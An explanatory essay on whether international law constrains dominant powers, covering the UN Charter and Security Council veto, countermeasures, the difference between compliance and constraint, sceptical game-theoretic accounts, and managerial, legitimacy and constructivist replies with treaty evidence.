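# Whether International Law Constrains Dominant Powers

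## What would it mean for international law to constrain a powerful state?

International law is the body of rules that states accept as binding in their dealings with one another. It covers matters such as war, trade, borders, the sea, and the treatment of diplomats and prisoners. States have no police force over them to enforce these rules, and a majority of states cannot impose laws on the rest as a majority can within a country. States make most of the rules by agreement, and when one breaks a rule, the others have to decide what, if anything, to do about it.

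This arrangement affects states unequally. A small country that breaks a trade treaty with its larger neighbours may lose its export markets. A dominant power, meaning a state that no other state or likely coalition can readily coerce on the matter at hand, has much less to fear. Dominance depends on the matter, so a country may be able to ignore its neighbours over a border and still need them for its gas. A hegemon is a state that is dominant on most matters. Lawyers and political scientists have long disagreed over whether the law changes what dominant powers do or they merely happen to follow it when it suits them.

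The disagreement became more pressing in the first three months of 2026, when the United States withdrew from 66 international organisations, seized the sitting president of Venezuela and took him to New York for trial, and joined Israel in an offensive against Iran. Webb and Peterson (2026) recount these events in *Law and the International Order*. They maintain that international law still matters, both as a limit on violence and as a common language for states that want to object, though they grant that the events make it tempting to conclude that its influence is receding.

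### Treaties, custom and peremptory norms

Article 38 of the Statute of the International Court of Justice, the main court of the United Nations, lists the kinds of law that the judges must apply. Lawyers generally use this list, which begins with treaties, as a catalogue of the sources of international law. A treaty binds only the states that join it, so a state that dislikes the terms can stay out.

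The Statute's next source is customary international law, which it describes as "a general practice accepted as law". States must generally follow the practice and believe that the law requires or permits it, a belief lawyers call *opinio juris*. Governments roll out red carpets for visiting presidents, for example, but the practice remains a courtesy because they don't think the law requires it. Custom is hard enough to distinguish from habit that the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, drew up a set of conclusions on how to do it, which the UN General Assembly welcomed in 2018. A customary rule can bind a state that never signed anything. To escape an emerging rule, a state has to object repeatedly while the rule is forming, which makes it what lawyers call a persistent objector.

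A few rules, called peremptory norms, bind every state regardless of consent, and neither a treaty nor a persistent objection can release a state from them. The ban on genocide is the standard example. Under most of international law, by contrast, a state's obligations come from its own agreement.

### Force and the Security Council

The central rules on war are in the United Nations Charter of 1945. Under Article 2(4), members must refrain from threatening or using force "against the territorial integrity or political independence of any state", or in any other way that conflicts with the UN's purposes. The Charter allows two exceptions. First, Article 51 preserves a state's right to defend itself, alone or with allies, "if an armed attack occurs", until the Security Council has taken the necessary measures. The state must immediately report its actions to the Council. Second, once the Council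 has found a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, it can order sanctions under Article 41 and, if those would not be enough, military action under Article 42. Article 25 obliges all members to carry out the Council's decisions. Much of the legal argument over particular wars concerns how broadly to interpret Article 51.

The Council has fifteen members. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States sit permanently, and the General Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms. A decision on anything beyond procedure needs nine votes, including, under Article 27(3), "the concurring votes of the permanent members". This phrase creates the veto, though the article doesn't use that word. A single permanent member can defeat a resolution by voting no, even if the other fourteen members support it.

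Article 27(3) also requires a state that is party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on settling that dispute peacefully under Chapter VI. This requirement does not apply to Chapter VII, which gives the Council the power to order sanctions and force. A permanent member that has invaded its neighbour can therefore veto measures against itself under Chapter VII without breaching the Charter. It can also block its own expulsion, because the General Assembly can expel a member only on the Council's recommendation. The Assembly, in which each state has one vote, can only make recommendations on peace and security.

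The veto is a legal power, while dominance depends on who can coerce whom. The two often go together, but a permanent member may be open to pressure on trade or energy, and a state without a permanent seat may dominate its region.

### Courts and self-help

The International Court of Justice can hear a case against a state only if that state has consented. Under Article 36 of the Court's Statute, the two sides can refer a dispute to the Court together, or they may already have joined a treaty with a clause that sends disputes there. Each may also have made a standing declaration that accepts the Court's jurisdiction towards any other state that accepts the same obligation. States can attach conditions or a time limit to these declarations. If the parties disagree about whether consent exists, the Court decides. If a state has consented but does not take part in the case, Article 53 allows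 the other side to ask for judgment in its favour. The Court may grant this once it is satisfied that it has jurisdiction and that the claim is sound in fact and law.

Article 94 of the UN Charter commits every member to comply with International Court of Justice judgments in cases to which it is a party. If the losing state refuses, the winner can ask the Security Council to act, but a permanent member that lost the case can veto enforcement.

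What remains to an injured state is self-help. If another state has broken an obligation towards it, it may suspend obligations of its own in return. Lawyers call such steps countermeasures, and Article 22 of the International Law Commission's *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) includes them among the circumstances that make an otherwise unlawful act lawful. In a draft commentary on the articles, the International Law Commission (2001) set out the limits:

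- The other state must actually have committed a wrong. An injured state that misjudges this acts at its own risk and may itself have to answer for a breach.
- The aim must be to make the wrongdoer stop and repair the damage. Punishment is not a lawful aim.
- The measures must be proportionate, temporary and, as far as possible, reversible.
- They may not involve force or breach a peremptory norm.
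- The injured state must first demand compliance and offer to negotiate.

A state responding to a breach need not suspend the same obligation that the wrongdoer broke, though a close match makes it easier to show that the response is proportionate. States can also use retorsion, meaning unfriendly acts that break no obligation, such as ending voluntary aid. In one arbitration over an air services agreement, the tribunal found that France had broken the agreement and that the United States had responded lawfully.

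The Commission warned that states can abuse countermeasures and that inequality between states makes this danger worse. Inequality also makes countermeasures less effective for weak states. A large economy can seriously damage a small one by suspending a single trade concession, but a small economy that does the same may have little effect on a large one.

### Compliance and constraint

A state can comply with a legal rule without being constrained by it. Compliance is behaviour that matches the rule, whatever the reason. A rule constrains a state only if the state would have acted differently had the rule not existed. Meyer (2014), in *How Compliance Understates Effectiveness*, uses the same but-for test but calls the result effectiveness.

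Raustiala (2000), in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*, collects cases in which states complied with treaties that did not constrain them. For most of their history, the whaling treaties set total catch quotas at roughly what the industry wanted to catch. The quotas saved almost no whales, though compliance looked nearly perfect until evidence emerged that the Soviet Union had falsified its figures. After the Soviet economy collapsed, the Soviet Union's successor states met many of their environmental commitments because their factories had closed. Meyer gives a related example from the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty that measured emissions cuts against 1990 levels. Russia had already made huge reductions by the time it ratified, for reasons unrelated to the treaty.

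A law can also change behaviour when people break it. Most drivers exceed the speed limit, yet they drive more slowly than they would without one. Raustiala points to Montana, where the share of drivers going faster than 80 miles an hour rose from 2 to 5 per cent in the first months after the state replaced its numerical daytime limit with a requirement to drive reasonably. Los Angeles has violated federal ozone limits for decades, but its days of violation fell from as many as 180 a year in the late 1980s to an estimated 60 or fewer in 1999, and Raustiala partly credits the Clean Air Act.

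These examples weaken the best-known defence of international law, the American lawyer Louis Henkin's maxim that nearly all nations observe nearly all of their obligations nearly all of the time. Raustiala notes that the maxim would be just as true if every rule merely copied what states already did. The examples also weaken the usual attack on international law, since a violation does not prove that a rule had no effect.

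### Three grades of constraint

Constraint comes in degrees. Suppose a large state wants a naval base on a small neighbour's island, and the neighbour could not resist a landing.

International law may constrain a powerful state by stopping it from doing something it would otherwise have done. For example, its ministers might shelve a military landing because the UN Charter forbids it, leaving their navy without the base it would have gained.

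The rule may instead change the act's form. The large state still gets its base, but it negotiates a fixed-term lease, pays rent, and leaves the neighbour with title to the island. The rule counts as a constraint here only if it changes the operation itself, and not just the justification that the government's lawyers write after the troops have landed exactly as planned.

The rule may instead make the act more damaging to the state that commits it. Suppose the large state lands its troops, and two allies respond to the breach by closing their ports to its fleet. Only part of such harm is due to the law. Even without legal rules, other countries would fear a state that seizes islands and would arm against it. The rule's effect is whatever they do in addition because the landing was illegal. This is also the weakest grade of constraint, because the large state landed anyway. The added harm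 constrains the state in the strict sense only if it leads the state to leave sooner, take less, or spare the next island.

### Why constraint is hard to observe

Because states choose their treaties, comparing members with non-members does not by itself show whether a treaty changes what states do. In *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen*, von Stein (2005) compares the problem to a drug trial in which patients decide whether to take the drug. She studied Article VIII of the treaty that governs the International Monetary Fund (IMF), using data on up to 133 countries between 1967 and 1997. States that accept the article promise not to restrict payments for current international transactions, such as imports. Countries that had accepted it restricted payments in about 26 per cent of the yearly observations, compared with about 76 per cent for the others. But the countries that signed had begun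 to change about four years beforehand, when the share with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 per cent, and the IMF encouraged countries to sign once they had removed their restrictions. Von Stein concluded that the legal commitment had little constraining power apart from the conditions that led states to make it.

Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both screen and constrain. A government that signs only treaties it intends to keep may still want to cheat in a later crisis, but by then it has staked its reputation on complying. The changes governments make before signing could also be an effect of the treaty, as they prepare to meet its terms. Simmons had earlier found that signatories were up to 27 percentage points less likely to restrict payments, and von Stein's method reduced this to 13. Simmons and Hopkins attributed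 most of this difference to modelling choices unrelated to selection. With those choices held fixed, correcting for selection lowered the estimate for the first year after a restriction only from about 14 points to 10. When they instead matched signatories with similar non-signatories, they found an effect close to the original one.

Simmons and Hopkins make the stronger statistical argument, but matching can pair countries only on traits researchers can measure, so it does not resolve von Stein's concern about unmeasured political will. Both analyses also average over many countries, so they cannot isolate a treaty's effect on the few states that nobody can coerce.

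Visibility distorts the record in the other direction, because defiance makes more headlines than restraint. An invasion causes public destruction and an emergency debate at the UN, while a plan that ministers dropped on legal advice may leave only a classified memorandum. Meyer uses the lawyer Peter Spiro's term "perfect compliance fallacy" for the resulting error, in which people see one violation and conclude that the law in general does not work. He adds that many rules are vague and that states often use a contested act to promote their own reading of them. A state that appears to breach a rule may therefore intend to keep it and be negotiating over what it requires.

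Powerful states also help write the rules, often so that they need to change little themselves. When governments negotiated a treaty on acid rain, the United States argued for a standard based on the best available technology. Meyer explains that it had already installed much of that technology, so it would largely have complied from the start. A percentage cut from current emissions would have cost it more, because it had already made the cheap reductions. When a state complies with a rule like this, its compliance is not evidence that the rule constrains it.

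The informative cases are those in which the law required one thing and the state had good reason to want another. In each case, the analyst asks what the state did and what it lost as a result. An analyst who infers the state's interests from its conduct will conclude that every act of restraint was in its interest, which makes constraint impossible by definition. Evidence of what the state wanted therefore has to come from elsewhere, such as plans drawn up before the legal advice arrived, arguments inside the government, or the state's behaviour in similar situations where no rule applied.

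## Why do sceptics expect the strongest states to comply only when it suits them?

Sceptics argue that powerful states follow international law when it matches what they already want, or when breaking it would do them more harm than good. Realists, a school of international relations scholars, base this argument on the struggle among states for security and power. Legal scholars who use rational-choice theory, which models people and institutions as choosing whatever best serves their goals, base it on the gains that states can make by cooperating.

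### Realism

Realists begin with the absence of a world government. Mearsheimer (1994) sets out five assumptions in *The False Promise of International Institutions*. No authority stands above states, every state has some ability to attack others, and no state can be certain of another's intentions. States want above all to survive, and they think strategically about how to do so. He concludes that states never stop competing for security. They often cooperate, but war always remains possible.

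In "The False Promise of International Institutions", John Mearsheimer argues that the great powers design international rules around their own calculations, and that the rules have "no independent effect on state behavior". A hegemon whose interests change would therefore have no reason to keep following the old rules. Elsewhere in the article he grants institutions a minimal influence, at the margins. He defines institutions as sets of rules about how states should cooperate and compete, so his argument covers treaties. But he is asking whether institutions prevent wars. Even if he is right that they don't, a great power might still obey a tariff ruling that it would rather ignore.

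Earlier realists took international law more seriously. The British historian E. H. Carr and the German-born scholar Hans Morgenthau both regarded it as a system of law, though a more primitive one than domestic law, as E-International Relations' *E.H. Carr, Hans J. Morgenthau, and International Law* explains. Morgenthau accepted that rules bind the states that consent to them, but he thought states kept a great deal of freedom by making the rules vague and attaching many conditions and reservations. A powerful state therefore often has no need to break a rule, because it can choose the interpretation it prefers.

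Morgenthau believed that states have a will to power, while Kenneth Waltz, the other leading realist of the later twentieth century, assumed only that they want to survive and therefore seek security. Mearsheimer describes his own view as closer to Waltz's.

Keohane and Martin (1995), in *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory*, replied that governments invest a great deal in international institutions, and would be collectively deluded to do so if institutions had no effect. Ruggie (1995) pointed to the United States after the Second World War. Its leaders wanted to manage the balance of power, but they also pursued institutional aims for the United Nations, NATO and European unification, against realist opposition at home. Waltz later answered that Keohane and Martin in effect agreed with Mearsheimer, since they accepted that institutions depend on power and interest. The replies show that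 the strongest state of the time thought institutions worth having. But a state may found an institution to organise other countries, so its support is weak evidence that the institution constrains it.

### Goldsmith and Posner's four explanations

In *The Limits of International Law* (2005), the American law professors Goldsmith and Posner argued that international law matters, but less than officials, lawyers and journalists believe. In their view, it results from states pursuing their interests and does not pull them to comply against those interests.

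These sceptics treated each state as a single actor and took its interest to be whatever its leaders preferred, except that they left out any preference for obeying international law for its own sake. They allowed that leaders might have this preference, but thought it a poor explanation, because saying that states comply because they want to comply does not help anyone predict when they will violate the law. That left them with four explanations for behaviour that matches a legal rule.

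Sceptics attribute some apparent compliance to coincidence of interest. Two navies may leave each other's fishing boats alone because the boats aren't worth seizing. Each navy would behave the same way without a legal rule, though a lawyer might describe the pattern as a customary one.

A strong state can also coerce a weak one into behaving as it wishes. Goldsmith and Posner compared this to predatory pricing, where a monopolist sells at a loss to drive out a competitor. A strong state may similarly accept losses to punish one small country so that others obey. The resulting rule constrains only the weak states.

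In cooperation, each side would gain by cheating today but holds back because it would lose more once the other cheated in return. For example, two governments might each like to open the other's diplomatic mail, but each refrains to protect its own.

Finally, states may need to coordinate. Ships have to use the same radio frequency for distress calls, and once they have settled on one, nobody gains by using another. The rule makes a difference because ships might otherwise miss each other's signals. A large state may still have the most influence over which standard everyone adopts, because smaller states lose more if their standards differ from the large state's.

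The two scholars had already applied the theory to customary law. Their 1999 article *A Theory of Customary International Law* examined the rights of neutral states in wartime, diplomatic immunity, the capture of ships at sea, and jurisdiction over coastal waters. It found that most of the supposed rules reflected only a coincidence of interest, and attributed the rest to coercion or to cooperation between pairs of states. Critics disputed these case studies.

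Goldsmith and Posner expect cooperation between two states to hold up better than cooperation among many, because when one member of a large group cheats, each of the others may leave the punishment to somebody else. Posner similarly wrote in *The Perils of Global Legalism*, a 2009 Rorotoko essay about his book of the same name, that states find it hard to punish violators because they have trouble cooperating, so violators often get away with it.

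### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

Cooperation is the only one of the four explanations in which a strong state gives up something it wants now and could take. Game theorists usually model it as a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two states decide separately whether to keep an agreement or break it. A state receives T, the temptation payoff, if it breaks the agreement while the other keeps it, R if both keep it, and P if both break it. T is larger than R, and R is larger than P. A state that keeps the agreement while the other breaks it receives the least.

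If the states met only once, each would do better by cheating, whatever the other did. Repetition changes this. Suppose each state keeps the agreement until the other breaks it, and then never cooperates again. Let d, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a state gives the next round relative to the present one, so that a patient state has a d close to 1.

A state that always keeps the agreement receives R in every round, which is worth R/(1 − d) in total. A state that cheats receives T once and P in every later round, which is worth T + dP/(1 − d). Keeping the agreement is at least as good as cheating when

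d ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

The numerator is what the state gains by cheating today, and the denominator is how much better off it is when it cheats successfully than in the breakdown that follows.

Suppose T is 5, R is 3 and P is 1. The threshold is 2/4, or 0.5, so the state cooperates if it values the next round at least half as much as the present one. Now suppose a stronger state faces the same temptation but suffers less from a breakdown, perhaps because it has other trading partners or a large home market. If its P is 2.5, the threshold rises to 2/2.5, or 0.8.

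Two equally patient states can therefore behave differently. With d at 0.6, keeping the agreement is worth 7.5 to either state. Cheating is worth 6.5 to the ordinary state, so it complies, but 8.75 to the strong state, so it cheats. If P, the strong state's payoff after breakdown, rises to 3, breakdown is no worse for it than cooperation, and no value of d below 1 is enough to make it comply.

The weaker partner can respond by offering better terms. If these raise the strong state's R from 3 to 3.75 while its P stays at 2.5, the threshold falls back to 0.5 and the strong state complies, but only because the agreement now favours it more.

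The model contains only two states, so it ignores third countries that see the breach and become warier of the state that committed it. Andrew Guzman's theory of reputation starts from this reaction. *The Promise of International Law*, a review of Goldsmith and Posner's 2005 book, argued within their framework that rational states have reason to value a reputation for compliance. The model also covers only one agreement, but a state that can withstand retaliation over fish may be vulnerable over gas. Finally, it assumes that an injured state will carry out its threat, even though ending an agreement may hurt that state badly.

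The calculation also depends on both sides being able to recognise cheating. Written law can help with this even if states are entirely selfish, because a treaty specifies which acts the other side will treat as a breach. But states weigh the same gains and losses when deciding whether to keep an informal agreement, so Goldsmith and Posner had to explain why states use treaties at all. They suggested that ratification reveals how much domestic support an agreement has, that binding agreements come with standard rules of interpretation, and that states use the legal form to signal a more serious commitment. These features may make a promise easier to believe, but they do not increase the harm from a breakdown for a state strong enough to withstand it.

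### Shallow treaties and high compliance

States choose which treaties to sign, so they can avoid the ones they would be tempted to break. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, used this point against scholars they called the managerial school, including Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes. These scholars had found that states generally comply with treaties and that enforcement has little to do with it. They blamed most violations on unclear treaty language, weak administration, or social and economic changes that governments could not control.

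Downs and colleagues compared judging states by how often they comply with treaties to judging school orchestras by counting wrong notes. An orchestra that rehearses less than its rivals may make no more mistakes than they do, because it has switched to easier music. Likewise, states may have good compliance records because they sign undemanding treaties.

They called the equivalent of musical difficulty the depth of cooperation, meaning how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. This is close to the definition of constraint, except that constraint concerns what the state actually does rather than what the treaty requires.

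They illustrated the argument with a model of two states that would each charge 100 per cent tariffs without a treaty. Each state values the next period at 0.95 times the current one. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 per cent survives if the injured state punishes a violation for two periods. Deeper cuts require longer punishments because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the treaty's benefits. Even permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than 37.19 per cent. That figure depends on the model's assumptions, but the pattern is the same as in the prisoner's dilemma above.

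The Cold War arms treaties between the two states that were hardest to coerce fit the sceptics' argument well. SALT II, signed by the United States and the Soviet Union, reduced the number of missile launchers and bombers but left room for nuclear weapons to increase by 50 to 70 per cent, which was compatible with what both sides already planned. Downs and colleagues make a similar point about the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, because most of the cuts in emissions came before ratification.

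Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a government that lost a trade dispute could block retaliation, and members authorised sanctions only once. When states agreed to deeper commitments and created the World Trade Organization (WTO), they also made authorisation of sanctions automatic unless every member objected. Downs and colleagues doubted that governments would have accepted the deeper commitments without stronger enforcement.

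Sceptics also disputed the claim that violations are mostly accidental. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s set a 33,000-ton limit for aircraft carriers converted from battle cruisers, but the American carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga* were closer to 36,000 tons. The Japanese cruiser *Atago* was 20 per cent over its announced size. Unclear wording or weak administration could hardly explain these excesses.

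Downs and colleagues acknowledged that some deep treaties have little enforcement, which is harder for their argument to explain. The agreement on intermediate-range nuclear forces abolished a whole class of missiles, and the START treaty cut strategic warheads by about 40 per cent. They questioned how deep these agreements were, because the baseline was the behaviour of a Soviet system that had since disappeared. This answer works better for START, signed in the Soviet Union's last months, than for the intermediate-range treaty, signed in 1987.

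Sceptics argue that to deter any state from cheating, a punishment has to hurt it at least as much as cheating benefits it, and an equal response in kind may not be enough. If other countries cannot hurt a dominant power that badly, the model predicts that they can hold it only to shallow treaties. A strong state can meanwhile enforce deep treaties against others. The United States, for example, has used domestic laws to enforce fishing and wildlife agreements unilaterally.

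### The 2021 retrospective

In *The Limits of International Law Fifteen Years Later*, Goldsmith and Posner (2021) doubted whether rules survive shifts in power, and whether states acting without a central enforcer can constrain the strongest among them. In their theory, states use law to secure gains they might otherwise miss, and the terms of a treaty matter a great deal to whether cooperation succeeds. They distinguished themselves from realists who give law little or no importance, and rejected the charge that they had called international law a fiction. The second sentence of their original book had described the claim that it is not really law as "misleading".

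Sceptics argued that events since 2005 had confirmed their doubts. Russia had annexed Crimea, China had ignored a tribunal's ruling on the South China Sea, and the United States had stretched the right of self-defence so far that, in their view, little remained of the rule against using force. The first Trump administration had also disabled the WTO's Appellate Body, which hears appeals in trade disputes.

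The WTO example complicates the argument of Downs and colleagues. Stronger enforcement may have made deeper trade commitments possible in the 1990s, but it also gave the WTO's most powerful member a reason to disable it later. A dominant power may be able to escape punishment by attacking the institution that authorises it.

Goldsmith and Posner conceded that their book had not predicted these events, though they thought it provided tools for understanding them. They added that a huge amount of international law, most of it between pairs of states, continued to work normally. They also noted that the many statistical studies published since 2005 had examined particular treaties rather than testing general theories. The record of the preceding fifteen years supports their theory less than it first appears to, because a theory in which law lasts as long as interests support it is consistent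 with both the growth of trade law and its decline. Testing the theory would require specifying the relevant interests in advance.

### Are a state's interests fixed before the law acts on them?

Farrell (2009), in *International Law Again, Part II*, raised this objection to Posner's later book. Farrell, a political scientist who uses rational-choice theory himself, argued that Posner's version is too vague. Posner counts security, wealth and even altruism among a state's possible interests, so very little that a state could do would go against its interest. If a government obeys a ruling that hurts it, for instance, one can say that it wanted to be seen as a good international citizen.

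Game theory makes the problem worse. The folk theorem shows that when players meet repeatedly and care enough about the future, self-interest can sustain a very wide range of outcomes. In the example above, a sufficiently patient state might comply with the agreement or settle into permanent mutual cheating, and both would be rational. The theory therefore allows for much more cooperation than Posner expected. Farrell considered narrower sceptical theories easier to test, because evidence can contradict a realist's claim that states care only about security.

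Other critics go further and argue that law helps to form the interests that Goldsmith and Posner take as given. Hockett (2006), in *The Limits of Their World*, maintains that people develop their preferences within a shared life governed by norms. An official's idea of what is good for the country may thus already include legal ideas about what a decent state does. Critics also object that a state has no single interest, since its ministries and officials have different loyalties and can use international law against each other in policy arguments.

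These objections weaken the broadest version of the sceptical claim. Goldsmith and Posner excluded a preference for compliance by assumption, so their model cannot show that the preference is absent or weak. At most, it shows that they can explain particular cases without it. Law can also affect what a self-interested state does, because a legal rule can change how other states will respond and therefore which choice serves the state's interest.

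Sceptics can attribute any act of compliance to a hidden interest, but their critics' claim is similarly hard to test, because they can say that law had a hidden influence on whatever interest a state has. To show that influence convincingly, critics would need evidence that a rule changed officials' minds or gave one ministry the argument it needed to overrule another.

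## Why might a dominant power obey a rule that costs it something?

Goldsmith and Posner's model excludes any wish to obey the law for its own sake. Other scholars think this omits much of what happens inside governments. Officials follow routines, regard some rules as legitimate, and have to defend their decisions to colleagues, legislators and the public. These pressures don't require another state strong enough to punish a breach, so in principle they could influence a dominant power too.

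### Henkin's maxim

Henkin wrote in *How Nations Behave* that nations nearly always keep their obligations, though not out of respect for law alone. He expected a government to break a rule if the advantages clearly outweighed the disadvantages, but he thought this was uncommon because governments value orderly relations and a reputation for keeping their word. Simmons notes that some leading realists, including Morgenthau, would also accept that compliance is fairly widespread. By Henkin's reasoning, a dominant power would keep its everyday obligations but occasionally break a rule that kept it from something it badly wanted.

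In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) noted that people often claim, without offering evidence, that states almost always obey international law. They doubted that anyone could collect such evidence. Iraq, for example, invaded Iran and Kuwait but respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia, and it is unclear how a researcher should count the wars it didn't start. They considered the opposite claim, that states keep their treaties only when it suits them, just as impossible to prove.

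Looking only at commitments that became a burden is more useful. Chayes and Chayes cite a survey of two hundred years of American foreign relations by the political scientist Robert Keohane, who found only forty "theoretically interesting" cases in which a commitment had become inconvenient and the United States faced a serious question about whether to comply. Between 1789 and 1979, the United States made 10,189 treaties and other international agreements. Even allowing for cases that Keohane found uninteresting, most of these agreements probably never required the government to give up anything important. The United States could therefore have kept nearly all of them, as Henkin's maxim predicts, without international law constraining it much.

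### The managerial theory

Chayes and Chayes explain compliance mainly by what happens inside governments, starting with the negotiation of a treaty. An American position on arms control has to pass through the national security staff, the State and Defense Departments, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the Central Intelligence Agency and others, each with its own aims. These bodies often revise their ideas about what the country needs as they work out a common position. The treaty the government signs therefore already reflects its interests, some of which took shape during the talks.

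Once a treaty is in force, complying with it becomes part of government agencies' routine. Officials don't have time to reassess whether every obligation is still worthwhile, so they follow the rule unless circumstances have clearly changed. Officials who dislike the treaty usually argue about what it means. Anyone who proposes to violate it openly "bears a heavy burden of persuasion". Officials also share the widespread belief that states should keep their treaties.

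The managerial school blames most violations on vague wording, weak administration or outside changes, so it recommends clarifying the rules and helping states comply.

A very strong state rarely lacks money or expertise, so the theory predicts that it will routinely comply with its treaties and depart from them mostly where the wording is vague. The two superpowers' conduct under their arms treaties partly fits this prediction. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty required certain radars to stand on the periphery of the national territory. The Soviet Union built some as far as 400 kilometres from the border without a US reaction, then built another at Krasnoyarsk, about 700 kilometres from the nearest border. The United States put opaque shelters over missile silos during building work, although it had promised not to hide them from the other side's satellites and other monitoring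 equipment. Chayes and Chayes thought that both countries expected some such conduct. But it looks more like testing how much the other side would tolerate than like honest confusion, and a sceptic would have predicted the same behaviour.

The theory is also weakest when a state has the most at stake. Chayes and Chayes accept that states know they can break a treaty "in a crunch". A long negotiation does not always commit a government to the result, either. The United States sponsored the law of the sea talks, which lasted more than ten years, but a new administration found the resulting convention unacceptable.

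### Legitimacy

The American international lawyer Thomas Franck looked for the answer in the rules themselves. In *The Power of Legitimacy among Nations* (1990), he argued that a rule pulls states towards compliance when they believe that it came about, and that others apply it, through a proper process. He thought four features strengthen this pull:

- Determinacy: the rule is clear enough for a state to know what it must do.
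- Symbolic validation: signs of authority, such as formal ceremonies, mark the rule as part of the system.
- Coherence: the rule treats like cases alike.
- Adherence: the rule follows from accepted higher rules about how states make law.

If Franck is right, a dominant power should give up more to follow a clear and consistent rule than a vague or selective one. A navy can easily tell whether it has crossed a twelve-mile limit, but a government can nearly always convince itself that its use of force was proportionate.

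The prohibition of force scores poorly on coherence because the Security Council's five permanent members can veto action against themselves. Franck's theory therefore predicts that the rule exerts only a weak pull toward compliance on the states whose restraint matters most. The theory is also hard to test, because the explanation is circular if scholars judge a rule legitimate on the grounds that states obey it. To avoid this, researchers would have to measure the four features before examining the record of compliance.

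### Interaction, interpretation and internalisation

Harold Koh, an American law professor who later became the State Department's legal adviser, thought states come to obey a rule through repeated arguments about it. *Why Do Nations Obey International Law?* (1997) describes three steps. In the first, interaction, someone challenges a government's conduct, perhaps by suing it or raising the matter at a conference. In the second, interpretation, a court, a legislature or an international body decides what the rule requires in that case. In the third, internalisation, the government writes that interpretation into a statute, a military manual or a ministry's procedures. Later officials then follow it without considering each time whether to obey international law.

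This process can work even if foreign states have no power over the government, but it depends on people who can challenge the government and on institutions it cannot easily ignore. Two equally strong states should therefore behave differently if one has independent courts and a free press and the other does not.

Koh later used similar ideas to defend international law during the first Trump administration. Hakimi replied that his claims about how well international law works were "overdrawn or unsubstantiated", though not wrong. The three steps describe how a rule might take hold, but not how often it does so or how long the effect lasts when a new government dislikes the rule.

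*Why Do Nations Obey Custom* offers a similar account of customary law. Through their dealings with one another, states come to share a belief that a rule exists, and acting on that belief strengthens it. Presumably, each open violation could also weaken it a little.

### Identity and recognition

Constructivists, a school of international relations scholars, argue that shared ideas shape what states want. A government that thinks of its country as a law-abiding democracy may never seriously consider torturing prisoners, even if nobody would find out.

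Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink described how such ideas spread through a "norm cascade". Campaigners first persuade a few governments to adopt a norm. Once enough have done so, others follow because they want to count as respectable members of international society, and eventually people take the norm for granted. Thomas Risse, Stephen Ropp and Sikkink applied similar reasoning to repressive governments. A government accused of abuses typically denies them, then makes small concessions to quiet its critics. The critics can then hold it to those concessions, and it starts arguing about whether it has met the standard instead of whether the standard applies.

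How a dominant power is likely to act depends on how it sees itself. A state that wants recognition as a responsible leader may accept losses that a sceptic would expect it to avoid, while one that thinks its special role exempts it from ordinary rules may break them without believing it has done wrong.

Researchers' methods may partly explain the disagreement over these theories. Hug and Wegmann (2012) relay the observation that constructivists mostly use case studies and find that campaigning organisations considerably improve respect for human rights, while scholars who start from rational choice mostly use statistics and find mixed results. Case studies can trace how an argument spreads through a ministry, but researchers may choose campaigns that are famous because they succeeded. Statistical studies avoid this selection problem but can miss a slow change in what officials consider acceptable.

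### Human rights treaties

Human rights treaties are a good test of these theories because other states have little reason to enforce them. A government that jails its critics does not directly harm its neighbours, and they gain nothing by jailing their own critics in return. Even a small state therefore faces little outside enforcement of these treaties, much as a dominant power does in other areas of international law.

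In *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?*, Hathaway (2002) studied data from 166 countries over nearly forty years, covering genocide, torture, fair and public trials, civil liberties and the political representation of women. She first compared countries that had ratified human rights treaties with those that had not, then accounted for other influences on their behaviour, including economic development, war and democracy.

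Countries that ratified generally had better ratings than those that did not, though many of them broke the treaties. After Hathaway accounted for other influences, ratification often went with worse practices than expected. She found no treaty that was reliably associated with better practices across all countries, though ratification did seem to go with better practices among full democracies. In *Two Cheers for International Law*, she adds that countries that had joined the convention against torture tortured about as much, on average, as those that had not. China was among the members with documented abuses.

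She did not conclude that the treaties made governments worse, since countries with bad records might be more likely to ratify, or outsiders might learn more about abuses in countries that had ratified. But she thought ratification might sometimes do harm. When nobody checks the results, a government can easily use ratification to show support for human rights, which may reduce the pressure for harder reforms.

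Simmons was more hopeful in *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009), arguing that treaties work through domestic politics. Ratification can put an issue on the national agenda, give people grounds to sue, and encourage citizens to organise around a right their government has formally accepted. The effects were strongest in countries that were partly democratic or in transition, because citizens of stable democracies already have most of these rights and citizens of stable autocracies find it too dangerous to demand them.

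Hathaway saw the benefit among full democracies and Simmons mainly in countries in political transition, but both agree that a treaty needs domestic supporters who are free to use it. The studies reviewed in *Justice Lost* similarly offer some hope for democratic and democratising states but much less for the most repressive ones. If Simmons is right, a treaty is unlikely to have a large effect in either China or the United States, because China is a stable autocracy and most Americans already had strong legal protections.

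### Money and trade

Article VIII of the IMF agreement, in which states promise not to restrict payments for current transactions, better supports the view that treaties constrain states. States that accept it cannot formally withdraw the promise, and the IMF does not directly reward acceptance or punish refusal. Simmons argued that governments accept it to convince doubtful investors that they will keep their economies open. Breaking the promise then damages their standing with those investors.

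Von Stein disputes this explanation by pointing to how governments behaved before they signed. Von Stein found that countries that would accept the article within four years were 18 per cent less likely to restrict payments than other non-signatories, after accounting for measurable differences. Their behaviour was already indistinguishable from that of countries that had signed. Restrictions were least likely in the year of signature.

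Simmons and Hopkins reanalysed the data and also objected that von Stein's method relied on strong assumptions about how the unmeasured influences were distributed. They added that the method was statistically inconsistent, meaning that more data would not necessarily bring its estimates closer to the truth. Even if Article VIII does constrain governments, the effect depends on investors, according to Simmons's explanation. A country whose currency the rest of the world wants to hold has less need to reassure them than a country short of foreign exchange.

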